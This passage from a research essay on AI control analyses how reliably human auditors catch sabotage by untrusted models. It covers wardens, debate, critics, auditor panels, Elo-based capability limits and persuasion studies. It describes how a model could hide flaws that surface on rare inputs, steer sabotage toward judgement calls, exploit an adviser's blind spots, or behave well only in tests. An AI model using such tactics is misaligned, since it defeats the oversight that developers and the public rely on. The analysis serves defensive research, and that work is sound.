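Wen and colleagues' programming result makes this less reassuring, because a passed test is weaker evidence than a failed one. Suppose a faulty program fails on 5% of possible inputs. Five randomly chosen tests have about a 23% chance of exposing the fault, and 34 tests, the average number in the standard set Wen and colleagues used, have about an 83% chance. But a model hiding sabotage could make the fault appear on only one input in 10,000, and 34 random tests would then have only about a 0.3% chance of exposing it. Tests that an auditor can rerun are therefore much better at protecting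 an existing finding than at producing a new one.

An average r can therefore be misleading. Suppose auditors stand by 95% of the findings they can demonstrate and 40% of those that rest on judgement. The 40% is the rate at which Anthropic's analysts kept their stated preferences. If half the findings are of each kind, the average r is about 68%. But a model that can tell the two kinds apart can put all its sabotage where findings would rest on judgement, and r there is 40%.

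## How far limits on the model and help for the auditor restore reliability

Most participants in the persuasion experiments talked with an AI alone and under few rules. A developer can change both conditions by restricting what the model may send and by giving the auditor a second model or a colleague to consult. If simple measures like these restore most of an auditor's judgement, human auditing will stay reliable for models well beyond those that an unaided person can audit, as the more hopeful researchers expect. Otherwise, the results for unaided people are a fair guide to when auditing stops being reliable.

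A measure's effect on auditors' time matters as much as its effect on r. Suppose persuasion has cut r to 40% in the usual example, so that the chance of a catch is 2.4%, and a new measure raises r to 80%. The chance doubles to 4.8%. But if the measure also doubles the time auditors spend on each item, q falls from 10% to 5% and the chance returns to 2.4%. People who expect volume to overwhelm auditors can therefore accept that a measure raises r and still doubt that it will raise the chance of a catch.

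### Limiting what the model can send

Shorter and slower messages protect r. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI lost its lead over coached debaters when the researchers limited the length and speed of its replies. Word limits can protect AI judges too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve maths problems and to criticise solutions, while a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. In early runs without word limits, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also ruled out more detailed criticism that might have helped the judge.

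An auditor would lose information in the same way. If an honest account of a change takes eight facts at about 30 words each, a limit of 150 words leaves out three of them. The limit also gives a dishonest model an innocent reason for omitting the fact that would reveal its sabotage. The auditor can ask for more, but longer conversations may not help. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment and found that people using an AI to answer factual questions were right less often when the conversation went beyond one turn. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that the extra turns caused the errors.

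Banning conversation altogether protects r best, but the auditor then takes longer to clear innocent work. A developer could instead have a trusted model reword the untrusted model's explanations. This would remove flattery and false urgency, but not a misleading choice of facts. Rewording can also lose detail. For example, "disables the check for repeated requests only" might reach the auditor as "disables the check", which sounds far worse. There is little evidence so far that also hiding the auditor's identity would help much, since the adversary Wachowiak and colleagues tested did not do significantly better when it had people's personality scores.

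Fixed answer formats protect r by making the model's claims easier to check. For example, the model might have to name a file, a line and a test, and state what the test will show, so that the auditor can run the test instead of weighing prose. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this approach. In the study, people checked the accuracy of AI-written sentences. They relied too much on an AI assistant that showed its verdict, confidence and reasoning. An assistant that showed only search results and quotations helped them when its hidden verdict was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong.

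However, the benefit disappeared as people gained practice. The assistant was also trying to help, whereas an untrusted model could choose its evidence to mislead. A fixed format also suits only questions with checkable answers, and it leaves no room to explain why one baseline was fairer than another.

Withholding the model's explanation until the auditor has recorded a judgement mainly protects d, because the model can no longer steer where the auditor looks first. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that reviewers who see a machine's verdict first are no longer independent of it, and cites research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to form a judgement before seeing its answer. The audit takes longer, because the auditor has to work out things that an honest model could have explained in a sentence.

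Recording a judgement does not stop people from abandoning it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), participants judged claims about COVID-19 and then questioned GPT-4o, which argued for a randomly assigned side. Participants who started with the right answer kept it only 49.3% of the time when GPT-4o argued against it. With the first judgement on record, a developer can at least see that someone changed their mind, and could require a new test or a second opinion before accepting the new verdict.

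### A second model that warns the auditor

Wachowiak and colleagues tested a *warden*, a second model that reads the conversation and privately warns the person when it detects signs of manipulation. The warden can't block messages or read the other model's private reasoning, and the person can ignore its warnings.

Each of the 120 participants made the hiring and file-access decisions described earlier, chose a strategy to present to a board, and picked a fund to invest in. The AI had a hidden goal in two of these four decisions, chosen at random, and was honest in the other two. Some participants had a warden throughout and the rest had none. The adversary was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

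The warden cut the share of decisions that matched the adversary's goal from 65.4% to 30.4%. The share fell by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access, 38 for the board strategy and 19 for hiring, though the drop for hiring could have been chance. Hiring is arguably the closest of the four to judging whether an odd design is worth its drawbacks, because no calculation or simple rule settles it. The warden was also prone to false alarms in the hiring task, where it often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering.

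When the AI was honest, the warden lowered the share of good decisions by 8.6 points. Some of this loss was mild. For example, people who became wary of giving the coding agent a folder usually offered to send it single files instead.

Small losses of this kind add up in an audit because honest explanations are far more common than dishonest ones. If one explanation in 1,000 were dishonest and the same rates applied, a warden would prevent about 0.35 bad decisions in every 1,000 and spoil about 86 good ones. That could still be worthwhile if a spoiled decision takes an hour of extra checking and a bad one compromises a safety system.

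The researchers also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in 14 scenarios, with language models in place of the people. A warden cut the adversary's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%. It also cut the honest AI's success rate by 14.8 points. The adversary's success rate was 23 points higher with a bare notice of risk than with detailed warnings. But the simulated people followed the warden's advice more closely than real participants did, so the simulation is more useful for comparing wardens than for predicting how much one would help an auditor.

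An auditor's position would differ from the experiment in two ways. The participants were members of the public making unfamiliar decisions, and experts might need the warnings less or resent them more. The adversary was only following a prompt and had not been trained to get past the warden.

### Debate

In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. In an audit, one model might defend a code change while another argues that it contains a flaw.

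Researchers usually compare debate with a setup in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong, and answers the judge's questions. This setup resembles an ordinary audit, in which the auditor questions a single model that may be lying.

Early results on debate were mixed, according to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, debate worked better than a lone adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the human judges' errors with lone advisers to advisers who obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent would have had a reason to point out. Debate helped less in later tests where AI judges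 had all the same information as the debaters. An auditor who can open every file but has time to read only a few is somewhere between a judge who cannot see the text and one who has all the debaters' information.

Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues have since run larger comparisons with human judges.

| Claims judged | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 (2025) | Lone adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
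| COVID-19 (2025) | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Science and technology (2026) | Lone adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Science and technology (2026) | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |

The COVID-19 experiment also suggests how much debate might raise r. Participants with mainstream views who started with the right answer kept it in about 87% of debates, even though one debater always argued against it. When a lone adviser argued against their right answer, they kept it only 39.5% of the time. If r took these values in the usual example, the chance of a catch would be 5.2% with debate and 2.4% without it. Participants sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19 gained less from debate, and their advantage over those with a lone adviser could have been due to chance.

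Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate each other. The researchers arranged for about half of their participants to begin with a false belief about the topic, which is why accuracy started so low. Debate improved accuracy significantly, but only to 57.6%, which is not much better than a coin toss. Judges who were at least 85% confident after hearing the arguments were right 75% of the time, but they made only 27.6% of the judgements. An audit that accepted only verdicts this confident would have to send nearly three quarters of its cases to someone else.

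Simpler ways of showing people both sides have worked less well. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. They were more accurate than the other half when the model was wrong, but not overall. Reading both arguments might still help auditors, since a missed sabotage can do far more harm than a false alarm. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online, some with guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

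All of these experiments gave the judge a specific claim to decide. In an audit, the opposing model would first have to find the flaw, and if it were a copy of the model that planted the flaw, it might not report it. A weaker trusted model would be safer, but might lose the argument even when it was right. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier developer using debate or similar methods in production.

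### Critics

A *critic* is a model that reports flaws in a piece of work, so it mainly affects d. Earlier research found that critics helped people to spot flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also reported problems that didn't exist. Jain and colleagues point out that CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code, did better than individual people, but that adding a person did not improve its results. If that holds in general, the human auditor contributes little to finding ordinary flaws, and the reason to keep one is to catch flaws that the critic misses or withholds.

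In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps AI judges assess answers to programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic made the judge's verdicts more accurate, mainly because the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairings, it made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims.

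Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and human judges may behave differently. In the experiment, nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. An auditor might therefore save time by reading one short critique and still get most of the available help.

### Several auditors

If three auditors each miss 40% of flaws and their errors are independent, all three miss a given flaw 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, of the time. The gain from using three auditors depends on how many of them must object before the developer stops the work. The table is for auditors who each wrongly flag 5% of innocent items.

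| Rule | Harmful items flagged | Innocent items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 60% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 93.6% | 14.3% |
| At least two of three | 64.8% | 0.7% |

Requiring two objections catches only slightly more sabotage than a single auditor, but it removes most false alarms. If one item in 1,000 were harmful, about 8% of flags would be correct instead of 1.2%, which should make auditors less inclined to dismiss them.

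Three auditors also take three times as many hours as one. If they all examine the same 10% of the work and any one of them can stop it, the chance of a catch rises from 6% to 9.4%. If they divide the work and examine 30% of it between them, the chance rises to 18%. Assigning several auditors to the same item therefore makes sense mainly for work so sensitive that the developer already examines all of it.

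Real auditors' errors are rarely independent, because a flaw that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the next. Ghanem uses a standard formula for the failures of a program's builder and its checker, and it applies equally to two auditors:

chance that both miss = (first auditor's miss rate × second auditor's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how much two auditors tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose each auditor misses 10% of easy flaws and 70% of hard ones, and half of all flaws are hard. The average miss rate is still 40%, but two auditors both miss 25% of flaws instead of 16%, so the covariance is 9 percentage points. Three auditors all miss about 17% instead of 6.4%.

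Actual groups show the same shortfall. In Jain and colleagues' study, people who checked sentences without AI help were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote, with an average of 5.5 people per sentence. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of five such people would have been right about 90% of the time. Most of the nearly 20-point gain in accuracy that Carro and colleagues report with voting came from the debate before the vote. After the debate, individuals were right about 61% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a simple vote and 65.3% for a vote weighted by confidence, and discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy.

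Persuasion can remove what is left of the benefit of using several auditors. Suppose three auditors have all found a flaw, and the model's explanation for it persuades 60% of auditors. If each auditor decides independently, the explanation persuades all three only 21.6% of the time. But if it works because it is plausible and hard to check, it will probably persuade all three or none of them. In the extreme case, it persuades all three 60% of the time, so the two extra auditors add nothing. The model may not need to talk to all three, because an auditor who believes the explanation can repeat it to the others. Auditors keep more of their independence if they record their verdicts before conferring and only one of them sees what the model wrote.

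### When the adviser is misled

An auditor who uses a warden, debater or critic is relying on another AI system as an adviser, and a model that can mislead an expert might also mislead the expert's AI adviser. An argument that misleads one widely used adviser would weaken every audit that relies on that adviser.

A misled adviser can be worse than none, because the auditor is reassured when it gives no warning. Suppose an auditor working alone stands by 60% of findings. With an adviser that recognises 80% of misleading explanations, the auditor stands by 90% of findings when the adviser gives a warning and 30% when it doesn't, so the average r rises to 78%. But if the model could predict which explanations the adviser would miss, it could use only those, and r would fall to 30%, half what the auditor managed alone.

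One reply is that an adviser can be useful without being as capable as the model it watches. In Wachowiak and colleagues' simulation, the adversary succeeded 13.5% of the time when the adviser, called a warden, was no more capable than the person it was protecting, and 10.8% when the warden was as capable as the adversary. But the researchers had told the wardens to look for clear signs of manipulation, such as guilt, false urgency and growing pressure. A model that told the truth selectively might show none of these signs. The agents in Anthropic's experiment, which were instructed not to misrepresent the data, would have been a harder test for a warden.

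Training could also teach a model to make errors that a fixed adviser misses. Kenton and colleagues trained a model to satisfy an AI judge without a critic, and it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer when a critic trained alongside the model. This suggests that an adviser can remain useful during such training if it improves along with the model, although the evidence comes from maths problems and an AI judge.

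The auditor can also check what an adviser says instead of trusting it. If a critic claims that a program fails on an empty list, the auditor can run the program on one. But in the two pairings where Elasky and colleagues' critics made no difference, the judges checked much less once a critic had given its opinion, and they treated that opinion as evidence in itself. Human reviewers may do the same, since those who started from an AI-written code review concentrated on the places it had pointed to.

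Developers can also measure how far an adviser shares the model's blind spots. Ghanem proposes dividing the share of the model's own flaws that a checker misses by the share of independently seeded flaws that it misses. If an adviser missed 45% of the model's flaws and 15% of the seeded ones, the ratio would be 3, a strong sign that it shares the model's blind spots. The measurement can include only flaws that someone eventually found, so the true ratio could be higher.

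Adding more copies of the same adviser is unlikely to help. Carro and colleagues found no significant gain from expanding a panel of AI judges from three copies of one model to seven. Mixing models from different companies is better, but Ghanem notes that these models are often trained on the same public data and make similar mistakes. He prefers conventional tools where they exist, such as programs that detect memory errors or verify a mathematical proof. Explanations cannot change these tools' results, but each tool covers only the faults its makers defined in advance, and none can settle the questions of judgement on which an auditor is easiest to persuade.

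## How reliability falls as the capability gap widens

After deciding how much help auditors get, a developer still has to decide how capable a model they should audit. One way to calculate a limit is to use ratings like those in chess. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) rated AI models on how well they oversee other models and how well they get past oversight, and measured how both skills change with general ability. Every overseer was an AI model, so although the method carries over to human auditing, the numbers may not.

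### Ratings for an overseer and a model

The difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. If E_G is the overseer's rating and E_H is the rating of the model it checks, the overseer's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

When the overseer and the model have equal Elo ratings, the overseer has a 50% chance of winning. The chance falls to 36% if the model is 100 points ahead and to 9% if it is 400 points ahead. The constants 10 and 400 in the Elo formula are conventions from chess. The chance depends only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 500 points to both leaves it unchanged.

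In an audit, one game would be one piece of flawed work, and the auditor would win by noticing the flaw and standing by the finding, so p corresponds to d × r in the earlier formula. It leaves out q, so an auditor who wins 80% of these games but examines a tenth of the work catches only 8% of attempts. It also leaves out false alarms, which a developer using these ratings has to limit separately.

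Engels and colleagues had each model play every other model as both overseer and adversary, and used the win rates to give each model a separate rating for each role. They compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply.

The researchers expected that as general ability increased, skill at any game would stay flat at first, then rise, then level off. A player who can't follow the rules gains nothing from being slightly cleverer, and two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one has greater general ability. A simple counting game showed all three stages. In the oversight games, the researchers used a simpler line wherever the data showed no plateau.

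### Four games

| Game | Overseer's task | Overseer's skill as ability rises | Adversary's skill as ability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group by discussion and voting | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Hidden code flaws | Decide whether a program contains a planted flaw | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
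| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Rises | Nearly flat | 9.4% |

The last column shows the chance of success for the best chain of overseers. In a chain, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still, until the last overseer checks the model the developer wants to use. Every link has to hold, so the chances multiply. If three links each hold 80% of the time, the whole chain holds about 51% of the time. The researchers calculated the result for chains of 1 to 20 links and kept the best. Since that range includes a chain of one, a single overseer working across the same gap would do no better than the table shows.

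The debate result is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. All four figures are projections. The general ratings of the models tested ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. To reach a gap of 400, the researchers extended the fitted lines and assumed that neither side's skill would level off before then.

The rules of each game strongly affect the overseer's chance of success. In the wargames, stronger overseers did better and stronger adversaries did hardly any better than weak ones, yet the overseer's projected chance is the lowest of the four games. This is because the game, in which a third AI decided what happened each month, was easy for the escaping model. Changing the number of villagers in Mafia would probably change the overseer's chance in that game too. The slopes are therefore more informative than the percentages,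 although both come from a handful of models available in early 2025.

### Persuasion against concealment

In the games, more capable debaters gained almost nothing over the judge, while more capable models got steadily better at planting flaws. This difference may not mean that a widening gap helps concealment more than persuasion, because a debater always has an opponent. When both sides become more persuasive, much of the gain cancels out, and the researchers call the flat line an expected result. An auditor questioning a single model has nobody arguing the other side, so debate is a poor guide to r in an ordinary audit.

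Mafia is closer to what an auditor faces, because the killer has to lie under questioning. Overseers did badly at it when the capability gap was large, even though skill at detecting the killer rose faster with general ability than skill at deceiving the group. That faster rise helps only overseers that keep improving. A human auditor's ability stays roughly fixed unless better tools or training raise it, so the auditor's chances depend on how fast the model's skill at defeating oversight rises with its general ability. If the same rates applied against human auditors, their chances would hold steady in debate and the wargames as models improved, and fall in Mafia and the search for code flaws.

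The code result is less alarming on closer inspection, because more capable models did better mainly because more of their flaws worked. The overseers were about as likely to catch a working flaw from a strong model as from a weak one. Suppose a weak model produces a working flaw in 40% of attempts and a strong one in 80%, and the overseer misses 30% of working flaws from either. The strong model succeeds twice as often (24% against 12%), but d is 70% for both. Engels and colleagues add that the flaws were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people.

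So the games don't settle which ability will defeat human auditors first. They give some reason to fear that skilled lying becomes harder to catch as the capability gap grows. The evidence that concealment also becomes harder to catch is weaker than the table suggests.

### Calculating a limit

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a human auditor has a rating of 1,200 at a certain kind of audit. A model with a general ability of 1,000 has a rating of 800 at getting past that audit, and that rating rises by half a point for each additional point of general ability. The developer wants the auditor to catch 80% of the flaws in the audited work.

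Turning the Elo formula round gives the lead the auditor needs:

E_G − E_H = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

For 80%, this is 400 × log₁₀(4), or about 241 points, so the model's rating at the audit can be at most 1,200 − 241, or about 959. That is 159 points above where it started. The model's audit rating rises half a point for each point of general ability, so this increase takes 318 points of general ability, and the limit is a general ability of about 1,318. If the audit rating rose a full point for each point of general ability, the limit would be about 1,159.

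| Required success | Highest rating the model may have at the audit | Limit with slope 0.5 | Limit with slope 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,200 | 1,800 | 1,400 |
| 80% | 959 | 1,318 | 1,159 |
| 90% | 818 | 1,037 | 1,018 |
| 95% | 688 | 777 | 888 |

Going from 80% to 90% eliminates nearly all of the margin above 1,000. At 95%, the model would have to be weaker than the one the developer started with.

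The limit is very sensitive to the auditor's rating. With a slope of 0.5, the model needs two points of general ability to gain one point at the audit, so an error in the auditor's rating shifts the limit by twice as much. If the true rating is 1,100 instead of 1,200, the limit falls by 200 points, to about 1,118. A developer can also raise the limit by improving the audit. Help that raised an auditor's catch rate from 80% to about 88% would be worth 100 rating points, and would raise the limit by 200.

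A plateau in the model's rating at the audit could remove the limit. If the rating levelled off at 900, the auditor would keep catching about 85% of flaws however capable the model became. People who think a clear failed test cannot be argued away are in effect assuming such a plateau for r. Concealment seems much less likely to level off so early, because larger and more complicated work has more places to hide a flaw.

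### Measuring the auditor with seeded faults

The human auditor's rating is unknown, but it could be estimated from the share of seeded faults the auditor finds. If the faults come from a model known to have a rating of 959 at this audit, an auditor who finds 80% of them has a rating of about 1,200.

A small test leaves a lot of doubt about that figure. If auditors find 40 of 50 faults, the 95% interval for their true catch rate runs from about 67% to 89%. That interval corresponds to auditor ratings from about 1,080 to 1,320 and, when the slope is 0.5, to limits from about 1,080 to 1,550. A developer could not tell from this test whether a model rated 1,300 was safely inside the limit or far beyond it. Finding 400 of 500 faults would narrow the interval for the catch rate to between 76% and 83%, and the range for the limit to between about 1,240 and 1,390.

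However, if one item in 20 contains a seeded fault, auditors have to check 10,000 items to encounter 500 faults. At 40 items a week, that is 250 weeks of work, or about a year for five auditors, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Seeding more faults would be quicker, but auditors who know that one item in three is faulty will look harder than usual.

Ghanem's conceptual paper, which has no new data, recommends measuring reviewers' unaided catch rate at regular intervals and reporting it separately for each type of fault. The test should include matched items without faults, which would also show the false alarm rate. Developers should keep the faults secret and change them regularly, because anyone who learns what the test contains can prepare for it. This advice is sound, but splitting the results by type makes each estimate even less certain. If the 50 faults are evenly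 divided among five types and auditors find eight of the ten in one type, the confidence interval for that type runs from about 49% to 94%.

The interval also does not account for the possibility that seeded faults may be easier to find than the model's own. If auditors miss 20% of seeded faults but would miss 40% of the model's own, the test overstates their rating by about 170 points and the limit by about 340. Ghanem's comparison of the two miss rates could reveal some of this error.

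One batch of faults also gives only one point on the curve. To estimate the slope, the developer would have to test comparable auditors on faults from several models of increasing ability. By recording verdicts before and after each model's explanation, the developer could plot d and r separately and see which falls faster.

### How persuasiveness grows with size and training

There is already some evidence about the model's side of the curve for r. In the first large study, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested 720 political messages by 24 models on 25,982 people. The results suggested that persuasiveness plateaus as models grow. The gains from size shrank quickly, and the leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth as large. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they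 wrote coherently and stayed on topic, which leaves little to gain once a model does both every time.

Size appeared to matter more when people talked with the models than when they read single messages. In a 2025 study of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 1.59 more points of attitude change on a 100-point scale. The gain was similar (1.83 points) among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, which makes size a more likely cause. Among models that companies had trained by their own methods, the gain was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85.

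Differences in training probably outweighed the effect of size in that last group. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. On the researchers' fitted line, a gain that large would take about 160 times as much computing power. The newer version also beat GPT-4.5, a much larger model by outside estimates.

Training aimed at persuasion made weaker models much more persuasive. The researchers built a system to predict which reply would move a person most, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidates at each turn. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from about 6 points to about 9, matching or exceeding the older GPT-4o. Companies' own models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

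Results like these are a problem for a capability limit because they mean the whole curve can shift while general ability stays the same. In the worked example, a training change that added 100 points to the model's rating at the audit would lower the limit from 1,318 to 1,118. A developer that had tested its auditors on last year's model would not know that the limit had fallen.

Later work also found large differences between companies. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. In the second, people talked with a model that argued against their view of either the minimum wage or college fees for illegal immigrants. Compared with a control group, Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded an extra 18.7% of participants to take its side, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%.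 Grok 4 was the least persuasive of these four, even though its developer had reported that the model scored 50.7% on a broad test of expert knowledge, about double the score of an OpenAI model released three months earlier.

That order also depended on the instructions. With a plain request to persuade, GPT-5 did best at 20.4%. When the researchers told the models to rely on information, GPT-5 fell to 11.0%, the lowest of the four, and Claude rose from 17.4% to 20.3%. These estimates are imprecise, but the drop for GPT-5 is large. Conditions can matter as much as the model. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI lost its lead over expert persuaders once its replies matched human length and speed.

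Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. The models they tested were indeed more persuasive than campaign advertisements, which an older model had only matched in a similar setting. But persuasiveness differed so much between models of the same generation that a forecast based on general capability could be far wrong.

### Why a general index can mislead

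Tests of persuasiveness disagree, which makes it hard to use persuasiveness as the scale instead. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models, mostly by having each model try to persuade another AI. They excluded one test because its results were too unstable. The rankings from the other eight had an average correlation of 0.25. Among the five most capable models, the ones a developer would worry about, the average was zero.

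The researchers also compared each ranking with general ability, measured by one test of knowledge and reasoning and another of following instructions. The correlation was 0.90 for winning an AI over to a subjective opinion and −0.57 for convincing an AI of a false claim. Taken literally, the second figure would mean that models get worse at deception as they become more capable, so developers could worry less about it.

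Capable models often declined to manipulate. In 64% of its paragraphs, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false claim it was supposed to support. When it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. Claude Fable 5.1 came first or second in four of the five tests of honest persuasion, but last or second to last in all three reliable tests of manipulation, one of which it refused to play.

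A low score on such a test can therefore reflect unwillingness rather than inability. That may be enough for a company deciding whether the public can misuse a model, but it doesn't help a developer who worries that the model might behave well in tests and differently later. If the rating came from a test that the model mostly declined, the calculated limit would be too high, possibly by hundreds of points. The developer needs to know how often the model succeeds when it really tries. Excluding outright refusals raised the average correlation between tests only to 0.34, so even then a result from one kind of persuasion may not carry over to another.

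Engels and colleagues used Chatbot Arena ratings as their scale, which has a different weakness. The ratings come from people's votes, and people may vote for an answer because it is agreeable or sounds confident. A model could raise its rating by becoming more persuasive without becoming better at code or research. The researchers call the ratings an imperfect measure of intelligence and suggest that voters' preferences may explain some of the odd results in their counting game.

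To make a decision about a model that already exists, the developer can have auditors check work that the model has deliberately made faulty, and measure how often they catch it. The developer needs a general index only to predict how auditors will do against a model that nobody has built yet. Such a prediction is safest when the existing and future models are close on the index and have similar training.

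### From a level to a date

To turn a limit of 1,318 into a date, the developer also has to know where its best model stands on the same scale and how fast its models are improving. If its best model is at 1,250 and successors gain 100 points a year, they would reach the limit in about eight months. But with the test of 50 seeded faults, the limit could be anywhere from 1,080 to 1,550, so the developer's models may have already passed it or may take up to three years to reach it.

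The speed of progress is also hard to measure, because it depends on the test. Chen and colleagues list how the best scores changed between June 2024 and December 2025. The last column of this table gives each change in Elo points, calculated by treating the test as an opponent of fixed strength.

| Test | June 2024 | December 2025 | Equivalent gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 54% | 93% | 420 |
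| Real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 32% | 65% | 240 |
| Research-level mathematics (FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3) | 1% | 41% | 735 |

Over the same 18 months, progress appears three times as large in mathematics as in software. None of these tests measures skill at getting past an auditor, so a developer that used one to track progress in that skill would be guessing which test most resembles it.

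Other measures use task length rather than rating points. Chen and colleagues quote an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the length of tasks models can complete with 50% success had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. To use either figure, the developer would first have to measure how many rating points at the audit correspond to each doubling. Even then, the date would be more than twice as far off at the slower rate.

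The auditors' rating can also change. The figure of 1,200 applies only if they have as much time for each item as they had during the test. If a growing workload cut their catch rate on the same faults from 80% to 70%, their rating would fall by about 94 points. The limit would then fall by about 190 points to roughly 1,130, which is below the model's rating of 1,250.

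## Where developers and regulators set the limit today

Google and OpenAI publish capability levels at which a model needs extra safeguards, and the European Union has rules on human oversight. None of these requires a developer to stop relying on human auditors once the share of flaws they catch falls below a set level. OpenAI comes closest, with a risk tier for models whose hidden flaws can "survive expert review", but it doesn't specify how often the flaws must survive for a model to qualify. The companies' writing on manipulation mostly concerns the public, not the people who check a model's work.

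### Google's manipulation level

Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out on 17 April 2026 and was still the newest edition in late September. Google builds the framework around *critical capability levels*, which describe the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and Google could reasonably expect this to cause more severe harm than there would be in a world without generative AI. Google calls this level exploratory and says it may change it substantially.

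The level covers people using a released or stolen model to manipulate others. Google's own staff could be among the victims, but Google doesn't name them as a target or ask whether a model might manipulate them for its own purposes. A model that reaches the level needs a safety case and a formal review before outside users get it. Google doesn't require that review for internal use, so the model could keep explaining its code to Google's reviewers without having passed a formal review.

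Google also recommends guarding such a model's weights against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. It advises against more expensive security partly because it expects society to be able to defend itself against large-scale manipulation. Society may be able to do so when a propaganda campaign runs for weeks, but an auditor may decide within minutes, and nobody else may see the conversation.

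A threshold for mass harm can also be a poor measure of the risk to an audit. A technique that sways 2% of people could change 200,000 votes among 10 million voters, but it would lower r only from 100% to 98%. A technique that sways 60% of code reviewers and hardly anyone else would lower r to 40%, but a test on the public would barely detect it.

The tests use members of the public. A company representative told Axios that they include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025), and Google DeepMind (2026) has since described the method. Researchers record each participant's attitude, then randomly assign the person to a group without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without such instructions. Afterwards they measure the attitude again and check whether the participant acts on it. Akbulut and colleagues used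 this method to study Gemini 3 Pro. The design would work for auditors with few changes, because researchers could measure their verdict on a piece of code instead of an attitude.

Other tests measure whether a model is willing to manipulate on a user's behalf. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade someone on harmful topics such as radicalisation, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on the extreme ones. These results matter for misuse but are of little use for auditing, where the danger is a model that manipulates without anyone asking it to.

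### Google's stealth level

Google's *tracked capability level* for stealth and situational awareness fits auditing better. Tracked capability levels, which Google introduced in version 3.1, are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches this one when it understands its setting and can get round "basic oversight mechanisms" well enough that, without added safeguards, Google can't rule out that it will significantly undermine human control. DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on tests of the same two abilities.

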